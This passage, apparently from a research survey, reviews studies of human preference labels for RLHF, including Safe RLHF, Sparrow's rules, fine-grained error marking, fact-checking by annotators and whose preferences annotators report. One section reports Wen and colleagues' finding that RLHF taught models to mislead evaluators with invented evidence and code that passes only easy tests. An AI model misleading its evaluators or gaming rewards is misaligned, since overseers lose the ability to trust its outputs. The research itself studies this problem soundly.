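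Leaving out one attribute at a time is a better test. Removing correctness lowered the score to 6.92, while removing any other single attribute lowered it to between 7.07 and 7.17. Users can also adjust the attributes after training. Raising the verbosity setting lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising the complexity setting increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1.

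### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness, two goals that Anthropic had found hard to balance. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of risk and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for each goal. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

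For comparison, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall preference on responses from the project's first round. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels and less than 80% of the overall ones.

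This is good evidence that annotators agree more easily on narrower questions. But those questions may leave some disagreement unmeasured. Two annotators can agree that one response is more helpful and the other safer, and still disagree about which the assistant should give.

The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" C on the harmlessness labels, with a cost above zero meaning unsafe. Training then maximized the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. It did this by maximizing

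R − λC

and adjusting λ along the way. When responses were too harmful on average, λ rose, and when they were safe enough, it fell.

The earlier request for a former wife's address shows why the size of λ matters. In these invented scores, the refusal with an explanation is more helpful than the one without. The same is true in the guidelines for PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the same group at Peking University, for a user who wants to hurt people with sulfuric acid.

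| Reply | R | C | Total if λ = 0.3 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare refusal | −1 | −2 | −0.4 | 1 | **5** |
| B: explained refusal | 1 | −1 | 1.3 | **2** | 4 |
| C: how to search property records | 3 | 2 | **2.4** | 1 | −3 |

The harmful reply scores higher when the weight on harmlessness is low, and the empty reply scores higher when it is high. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate ones did worse than adjusting the weight, λ, during training.

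After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. A model trained on the overall preferences also became more helpful, but improved much less on harmlessness. This difference can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the training algorithm also changed. The models with fixed weights also used separate labels, but did not perform as well.

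*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost, which means that many very safe replies can offset a dangerous one. For example, nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even this average limit.

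### The same pairs labeled both ways

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Their 166,800 preference labels include both separate and overall judgments of the same pairs. They used the overall preferences for ordinary RLHF and the separate ones for Safe RLHF, starting from three models of different generations. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

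| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by up to six percentage points. The algorithm also differed, so the table compares two complete methods, not just two kinds of label. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness in the same stage as the overall preference. This may have made their overall choices more careful than usual, in which case the comparison would understate the advantage of asking separate questions.

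The extra detail took a lot of work to check. The project employed 28 full-time annotators at roughly $8 to $9 an hour, and they sorted unsafe responses into 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Human quality inspection had slowed an earlier project more than any other step, so Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest labels and inspect a fifth of the finished work before people did. Annotators and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time, but that figure isn't broken down by separate and overall labels, and GPT-4's suggestions may have raised it.

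### One rule at a time

DeepMind divided good behavior much more finely for Sparrow, a chat model that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. An annotator saw one rule, tried to make the model break it, and reported whether it had. DeepMind kept the rules short and self-contained so that annotators could switch between them quickly.

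In a separate group of tasks, raters chose the reply they preferred overall from several options. Sparrow's training combined a reward for winning these comparisons with a penalty for breaking rules, so DeepMind did not have to write a rule for everything that makes a reply good.

Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that annotators did not always agree about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Some annotators lacked the knowledge to check a claim against its source, and some requirements were ambiguous. Asking about one rule at a time keeps each task small, but it takes many conversations to cover all 23 rules, and an annotator who is asked only about financial advice may leave a stereotype in the same conversation unmarked.

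People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and annotators preferred its replies to those of models that had only been given a prompt. The developer can also use the rule labels to see which rule the model breaks most, which isn't possible with a general "unsafe" label. DeepMind chose the rules to test the method and said the rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

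### Marking errors in the text

A score for a whole response doesn't show which sentence was at fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators use reference passages to mark errors in answers to factual questions. The annotators highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then looked for false or unverifiable claims in the rest. They also noted missing information and wrote a corrected answer. In a separate task, annotators from the same group compared answers on overall quality.

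The researchers trained one reward model for each type of error. Two scored parts of the answer, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The answer wrongly says that it takes longer, then correctly explains that the boiling point is lower there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the error. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy, and completeness adds 0.3.

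The language model therefore gets a signal about which sentence was wrong. But the rewards add up to +0.9 even though the answer's conclusion is false, while the reward model based on overall preferences gives a similar answer −0.35 in the same illustration. Adding up rewards can let a true explanation compensate for a false conclusion.

Comparing four answers to a question took about six minutes and cost $1.65, as did marking the errors in a single answer. Error marking therefore cost four times as much per answer. Annotators seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and better than they did on overall comparisons.

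The reward model for completeness identified the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences predicted the preferred answer 57.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The finished models differed less. Over 200 questions, annotators preferred the model trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time (61 wins) and the model trained on overall preferences 24.5% of the time (49 wins), with ties in the rest. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The lead was clearer on completeness alone, at 39 wins to 19.

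When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on the relevance reward from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. They were also more accurate and complete, but less relevant to the question. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the reference passages.

### Physicians judging sentences and whole answers

Rating smaller units doesn't help with every quality. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from real patients and collected three answers to each, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from a Llama model. Six physicians judged the 300 answers, three to an answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, for up to six sentences.

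The table shows agreement by Randolph's kappa. The sentence-level figures vary because the researchers analyzed those ratings in two ways.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues attribute the pattern to where physicians have to look for the evidence. A physician can often check a medical claim within one sentence, but relevance depends on how the sentences fit together. To judge whether an answer communicates risks, a physician has to notice missing warnings, and physicians didn't do this consistently in either format.

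The high kappa for correctness doesn't show that the physicians noticed the same errors, though they may have. Randolph's kappa is calculated as if random guesses would be spread evenly over the labels, so it rises when nearly everything gets the same label. Average sentence-level ratings for correctness were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. If each physician called 97% of sentences correct and chose the other 3% at random, they would agree about 94% of the time. With three possible labels, the kappa would be about 0.91.

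The format also changed which answers looked best. Physicians' answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when annotators judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them by sentence, while the two models' averages changed much less. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that annotators mistook the models' extra detail for correctness. Annotators may also have marked down short answers for omissions, which they could not do when judging sentences one by one.

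Physicians took 460 seconds per answer to rate sentence by sentence, compared with 239 to rate the whole answer. Rating three sentences produced nearly the same ratings as rating six, and took about as long as rating the whole answer. Physicians found the sentence task more demanding but less frustrating, and were equally confident in both tasks.

### Which labels train the better reward model

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference allows a closer comparison, because the same annotators rated and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

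| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Preference, ignoring its strength | 91.5 |
| Preference, weighted by its strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then weighted preference | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained only on preferences performed almost equally well. Discarding the strength of a preference, as most developers do, made a larger difference than choosing between ratings and preferences. Using both kinds of label gave the best result, which fits the earlier finding that annotators often prefer one of two responses with the same helpfulness score.

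The experiment provides less evidence on the value of rating several attributes. The best ratings-based model used only the helpfulness score, which is itself an overall judgment, and adding the other four ratings did not improve it. Annotators also rated the responses before choosing between them, so their preferences may have benefited from closer reading. Early in the project, Wang and colleagues derived preferences from differences between ratings and found these preferences comparatively poor for training Bradley-Terry models.

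### Spillover, omissions and fatigue

One objection to attribute ratings is that an annotator's impression of one quality, or of the response as a whole, can affect the other scores. In HelpSteer, correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness scores. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this to only 73.0%.

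In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was even higher, at 0.94. Annotators' ratings of one may have influenced their ratings of the other, but wrong answers are also less useful, and Nvidia's definition of correctness overlaps with helpfulness. Verbosity correlated with helpfulness at only 0.06, so annotators could evidently distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues argue that scoring verbosity separately helps keep a reward model from treating length as quality.

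Developers can reduce spillover by asking about one quality at a time, as DeepMind did with its rules, or by giving different qualities to different annotators. They could also test for spillover by adding a factual error to a response and checking whether its coherence score falls.

A list of attributes can also omit something important. Nvidia says that its list is not exhaustive, and none of the five scores directly covers tone. The person who asked what to do with a dead dog's bed might receive a correct, coherent and concise answer that is also callous. Annotators could mark it down only because Nvidia kept a broad helpfulness score alongside the narrower ones. DeepMind's separate preference task also lets annotators account for qualities that the listed attributes miss.

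Fatigue is a problem for both formats. Answering more questions takes longer, as the physicians' times show, but comparing long responses also takes effort. Wu and colleagues' annotators took about six minutes to compare four answers, as long as they took to mark the errors in one. Nvidia reduced the number of responses per prompt from four to two for HelpSteer2 to reduce annotators' mental effort. Checking only a sample of the sentences or rules reduces the work further but may miss a rare, serious fault.

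### Choosing a format

Separate judgments work better when the developer knows which qualities matter and expects them to conflict. Helpfulness and harm are the clearest case, because the developer may want to change the balance between them for different products without paying for new labels. Separate judgments are also useful for faults that annotators can point to, such as a false claim, and for finding out why a model is failing. The rubrics that AI graders now apply divide the judgment into smaller questions in the same way.

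Ratings also let a developer keep only responses above a fixed standard when assembling training examples, because a helpfulness score of 4 means the same thing for every prompt. A Bradley-Terry score, which is derived from comparisons, means little outside one prompt. Nvidia's best reward model, for example, gave scores from about −33 to 3.

An overall preference works better when the important qualities are hard to list or depend on one another, as in a poem or a condolence message. It also suits a developer who wants to learn how annotators balance competing qualities, and it can separate two good responses that would get identical scores.

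A developer unsure how to weight the attributes can collect both attribute ratings and an overall preference on a sample of pairs, then check how often the weighted scores favor the response that annotators chose. If the two repeatedly differ, the weights may be wrong, the list may lack an attribute, or annotators may be applying priorities that the developer doesn't share.

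## Checking facts versus judging how a response reads

Instructing annotators to put accuracy first works only if they can tell which response is accurate. In the ibuprofen example, the wording of the more thorough response doesn't show that its daily maximum is too high, so an annotator must already know the right figure or look it up.

Suppose every annotator who notices the error chooses the shorter, correct response, and 80% of those who miss it choose the thorough one. If 10 of 100 annotators notice the error, the correct response gets their 10 votes and 18 of the other 90. The fitted reward for the correct response minus that for the thorough one is log(28/72), or about −0.9, so training favors the response with the wrong dose. The two responses tie only when 37.5% of annotators notice the error, no matter how much the guidelines emphasize accuracy.

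### How much checking projects ask for

Two projects made checking easier by training models to quote web pages in support of their answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar model from DeepMind. The table compares these two projects' instructions with those of three projects whose models gave no such evidence.

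| Project | Instructions on outside research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | Fact-check specific claims, though the researchers expected little checking |
| Hugging Face sheet | Do light research on an unfamiliar subject, or skip the task |
| HelpSteer3 | Web search encouraged, language-model tools banned |
| WebGPT | None required; judge whether the quoted sources support the answer |
| GopherCite | None allowed; judge from the quotation on the screen |

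Anthropic told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but they often rewarded dead links, which Bai and colleagues say are probably one of the simplest lies to debunk. The false answer about US elections that fooled their preference model would also have been easy to check. It says there are 270 electors and that 250 are needed to win, but the real figures are 538 and 270.

Lambert's sheet for Hugging Face suggests that annotators do research only when a subject is unfamiliar, but they can also be wrong about subjects they think they know. Letting annotators skip tasks leaves fewer comparisons on subjects that few of them know.

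Wang and colleagues encouraged HelpSteer3 annotators to check facts by searching but did not require it. If only one annotator searched and reached a different judgment from the others, Nvidia's filter for outlying judgments could discard that judgment.

### Judging support instead of truth

OpenAI asked WebGPT's annotators to check each answer against the passages the model had quoted rather than research it independently, which OpenAI considered difficult and subjective. Annotators rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well the passages supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. When choosing between two answers, annotators were to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and then to whether it addressed the main question.

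A comparison took about ten minutes, though most of these steps were usually optional. At that rate, the project's 21,500 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Annotators agreed 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers. Nakano and colleagues argue that people can agree more easily on whether a source supports a claim than on whether the claim is true, but did not measure agreement on both questions.

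Annotators preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to answers people had written using the same browser 56% of the time. In another test, OpenAI removed the references and gave new contractors short instructions, which included checking non-obvious claims with a search engine. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider the first test more meaningful, partly because accuracy is hard to assess without references, even with a search engine.

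DeepMind's annotators could use only the information on the screen. They judged whether an answer was "plausible" (a reasonable reply in conversation) and "supported" (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They were told to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. Software made sure the model quoted its sources word for word, so annotators did not have to check for invented quotations.

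Raters judged GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

But an answer can have support without being true. Menick and colleagues had people judge the same answers in two ways, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Under the usual instructions, annotators found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When annotators saw each answer without its quotation, next to a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. At least 37% of the answers were therefore judged plausible and supported but not both truthful and informative.

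In one example, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Annotators' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true, and their instructions said not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. The format worked against that instruction because a truthful answer also needs a quotation, and few web pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

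WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA questions were true 75% of the time, compared with 22.4% for GopherCite. WebGPT's annotators rated the trustworthiness of sources, which may have helped, but the models, training and search methods also differed. WebGPT still used some poor sources, and in one case claimed that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

Both papers warn that this approach can reward a model for choosing one-sided evidence. An annotator who reads a convincing quotation from one study won't know that other researchers failed to replicate it.

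Still, judging whether quoted evidence supports a response has an advantage in training. An annotator who searches the web may choose a response because of facts that are not in the reward model's input. GopherCite's reward model received the same quotation as the annotators, so it could learn from the evidence they had used.

### Assertive answers hide more errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's style affects how many errors people find in it. They instructed five language models to answer in a cautious, assertive, simple or complex style. Crowdworkers who did not see these instructions then checked the responses for several kinds of error. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

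The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out responses that refused the request.

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did when no style was requested, and one eleventh as often when the responses were assertive. Crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found more. Complex language had little effect on how often crowdworkers reported factual errors, although they noticed less repetition in complex responses than the researchers did.

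The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 responses in each style. The crowdworkers' figures may understate what individuals noticed, because each label was the majority vote of about four people, with ties counting as half. If each person independently had a 30% chance of catching an error, majority voting would record about 22% of errors, close to the 21% implied by the first row.

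These crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both responses and check each for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look up facts, so the instruction probably had little effect.

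In an earlier part of the study, one group marked errors and another scored overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues also showed annotators some responses written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly called them irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt does not make a response's facts less accurate. A bad overall impression can therefore affect how annotators judge accuracy, even when they are asked about it separately.

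More assertive responses also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. If annotators reward confidence and miss errors in confident responses, training could make a model sound surer without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of this in Llama 2, the only model they describe as trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data. It sounded more assertive than other models whose responses scored equally well, but the models differed in too many ways to conclude that this training was the cause.

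### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small language models, one for reading questions and one for programming, and compared each before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They saw the passage, the model's answer, and the model's argument for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and people earned more when they judged correctly.

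Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
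|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one case, 58.5% of people's judgments were wrong, which is worse than chance. The first column of results covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isn't affected by any change in the number of wrong answers.

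Evaluators did not seem to try less after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited these as evidence that the answer was correct. Evaluators could have checked such claims against the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read carefully in three minutes.

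The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but often failed the evaluator's first test.

The programming result depends partly on the reward, since we should expect a model rewarded for passing two easy tests to write programs that fool people who use easy tests. The reading results are harder to explain this way because both reward models learned from human judgments. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in 2026's assistants. Evaluators also judged one answer at a time, and seeing a correct alternative might have helped them.

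### Citations nobody opens

Citations help only if people read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted its answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the relevant links were replaced with random ones taken from other people's questions.

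Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although they trusted relevant links more than random ones. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Participants checked a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and hovering over a number to see the web address counted as checking.

People who checked the sources tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but finding a poor source could also reduce trust. The participants were not annotators instructed to check sources, so the figure may have little relevance to a project like WebGPT, where reading the sources was part of the job. It is more relevant to public voting and to projects that show annotators links without asking them to open them.

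A smaller study suggests that people can miss errors even in feedback on their own work. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students rated a language model's feedback on their solutions to physics problems. Their average rating for correctness was 4.3 out of 5 when the feedback was correct and 4.0 when it was incorrect. Only nine of the students in this comparison had received incorrect feedback, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. But across all 64 pieces of feedback, 13 of which contained errors, only two students mentioned errors in their comments.

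### Time, expertise and separate questions

None of these studies varied only the time limit, so they don't show whether giving people more time would help. In Wen's reading task, one reward model learned from people who had no time limit. Training a language model with it increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points, about the same as the 23.5 points for a reward model that learned from Arena votes. Careful labels may not be enough if a model can still find arguments that mislead the reward model and later readers.

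Expertise is also hard to separate from effort. Hosking and colleagues found many more errors than their crowdworkers did, but the researchers also checked more carefully. Detail and length can sway specialists too. The physicians in *CQA-EVAL* seemed to mistake extra detail for correctness when they judged whole answers, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often preferred longer documents.

Asking annotators about errors before asking for an overall score seems to affect the score. In Hosking's study, the quality scores of people who had first checked for specific errors followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who judged quality alone. This change is easy to make, but it can only affect how much weight annotators give to errors they have found.

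Source material helps annotators most when it is short. GopherCite's annotators had a brief quotation to read, while Wen's evaluators had to search a long passage. A short quotation is faster to check but easier to take out of context, so a developer could show the quotation first and let annotators open the surrounding text if they have doubts.

### Help from another model

Language models can also help annotators by criticizing a response, dividing a task into smaller parts or writing tests for a program. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of AI-written critiques. Nakano and colleagues, like Menick and colleagues, suggest debate, in which a model also looks for evidence against the answer. This could expose one-sided quotations, but neither team tested it.

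Annotators may defer to the model even when it is wrong. The arguments in Wen's reading task were a form of AI help, and after the model was trained, its arguments persuaded people to accept about two-thirds of the wrong answers. A critique could mislead annotators in the same way by confidently reporting an error that isn't there. A developer could measure this by giving annotators some critiques it knows are wrong and counting how often the annotators follow them.

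Nvidia avoided this problem in HelpSteer3 by banning language-model tools. Wang and colleagues also note that GPT-4, when judging, prefers its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Annotators who asked it for help could bring that preference into data meant to record human judgment.

### When an instruction to verify is enough

Telling annotators to verify claims should work best for claims that a non-specialist can check in a minute or two. Most people can open a link, look up the number of electors or find the maximum dose of a common medicine. The developer still has to pay for that time and say which claims need checking, since annotators will rarely look up something that already sounds right.

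A program can do some of this work, such as testing every link and checking that a quotation appears on the cited page, but a person still has to decide whether the page supports the claim. For code, a full set of tests is better than the few an evaluator can write in ten minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the model was correct more often, and its wrong answers misled people much less.

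Automatic methods can fail too. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did no better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Claims that need expert judgment and have no automatic test are the hardest to check. An annotator told to verify a legal argument may read several web pages and still have to guess whether it is sound. Guidelines could let annotators mark such a comparison as "could not verify" and identify the claim they could not check. The developer could then send that claim to a specialist, or use the comparison only for qualities the annotator could judge.

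## Judging as the user versus judging by one's own values

An annotator who gets every fact right may still not know whose preference to report. Suppose a user asks for a two-minute speech for a city council candidate who plans to ban cars from downtown, and says to leave out the drawbacks. Response A is a rousing speech that argues only for the ban. Response B also supports the ban but spends half its length on shop owners' objections. The annotator drives downtown every day and thinks the ban is a terrible idea.

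Her label depends on which question the developer asks:

| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which response do you prefer? | B | It at least admits that the other side has a point. |
| Which would this user prefer? | A | The user wanted a speech without the drawbacks. |
| Which would most people accept? | Probably both | People expect campaign speeches to be one-sided, and few would object to a fairer one. |
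| Which fits the developer's policy? | It depends on the policy | OpenAI's 2022 guidelines let ChatGPT argue for using more fossil fuels, which suggests A. A developer that bars campaign material might want neither. |

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators dislike the ban and, when asked which response they prefer, choose B, the speech the user didn't ask for. The fitted reward gap between A and B is log(40/60), or about −0.4, so training favors B. If the developer instead asks the same people which response the user would prefer, 95 might choose A, and the gap becomes log(95/5), or about +2.9.

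In Coyne's terms, annotators who answer a question about other people's views are giving evidence, so their answers are only as good as their knowledge of those people.

### Guessing what a stranger wanted

OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to judge on behalf of its customers, doing their best to infer what each customer intended, and to skip any task that was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a user intended may differ from what a labeler infers from the prompt alone.

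Labelers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and a similar share as requests for opinionated content. Most prompts therefore seemed clear to them, but a labeler who confidently misreads a prompt won't mark it as ambiguous.

"The user" may also be more than one person. OpenAI's customers build products for other people, whose interests can conflict with the customers' own. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that maximizes the time people spend on a platform, which those people may not want.

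For borderline cases, OpenAI asks labelers which output they would rather receive. This test mixes the user's perspective with the labeler's own. The driver could imagine that she works for the candidate and choose A, or imagine receiving the speech as herself and choose B.

OpenAI checked whether its reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular labelers. It divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The labelers evidently had similar preferences, but this test can't show whether customers shared them.

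### When the judge is the user

Anthropic had annotators judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted. This works better for helpfulness than for red-teaming, where annotators might pretend to be bank robbers. Even a sincere annotator who is paid to think of a request may care less about the answer than someone who needs it.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with a much more varied group of 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community, culture or country disagree on.

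Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good.

Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and the researchers found that people preferred different answers even when their prompts matched. An outsider who saw only the question could not tell the fourteen users apart.

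To test how much the choice of judges matters, the researchers also had different samples of participants pick the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited other people. Small samples were more likely than large ones to pick a worse model, and letting one group choose tended to leave people outside it worse off. In the US data, the choice made by a sample of 100 white participants seemed to be better for the population as a whole than the choice made by a representative sample of 100, but worse for non-white participants. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared in a participant's opening set.

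Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, told these annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

Annotators started with prompts that the researchers had prepared and then wrote their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how much preferences vary on the same item. But with the prepared prompts, annotators are again judging answers to someone else's request. An annotator might have to choose between culture statements for a chain of luxury hair salons without ever having wanted one. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, used Community Alignment for comparison but kept only the prompts that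 annotators had written, because those were meant to bring out the annotators' values.

To check the annotators' work, Zhang and colleagues used attention tests, which can catch carelessness without penalizing unusual opinions. In one example, the prompt is a request for an essay for a school science project, and only one response is an essay. The others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Reviewers also read samples of the annotators' written explanations, and the project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its quality checks.

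Neither dataset represents the whole world. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* repeats this criticism. Community Alignment covers more languages, but its instructions were in English and the vendor screened annotators for some knowledge of English.

### How well people predict one another

Judging as someone else requires annotators to predict what that person would think. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, using comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 Americans rated each comment on how offensive they found it and how offensive they thought people with other political leanings would find it, which the researchers call "vicarious offense." Each comment's raters included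 at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, so the researchers could compare predictions about a group with the group's own ratings.

Republicans were the worst at predicting other groups' reactions, and their own reactions were the hardest for the other groups to predict. Democrats and Independents agreed closely with each other about what would offend Republicans, but their predictions were poor.

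In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used the same data to test whether one group's predictions could replace another group's ratings. They compared Independents' and Democrats' most common predictions of Republicans' ratings with the most common ratings Republicans gave. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.354 for Independents and 0.247 for Democrats.

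Those predictions may have been no closer to Republicans' views than non-Republicans' own reactions were. When people reported only their own reactions, the most common rating among non-Republicans matched the most common rating among Republicans with an alpha of 0.394. The comparison is rough, because the non-Republican group combines Democrats and Independents, and a larger group gives a steadier result.

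Republicans also agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when reporting their own. This could happen if they shared a stereotype of each group, since a stereotype varies less than people's real reactions.

Agreement scores don't show whether people overestimate or underestimate offense. In one of Weerasooriya and colleagues' examples, a comment said that Donald Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to agree, but Independents didn't find it offensive. Republicans may have projected their own reaction onto others, though one comment can't establish a general tendency.

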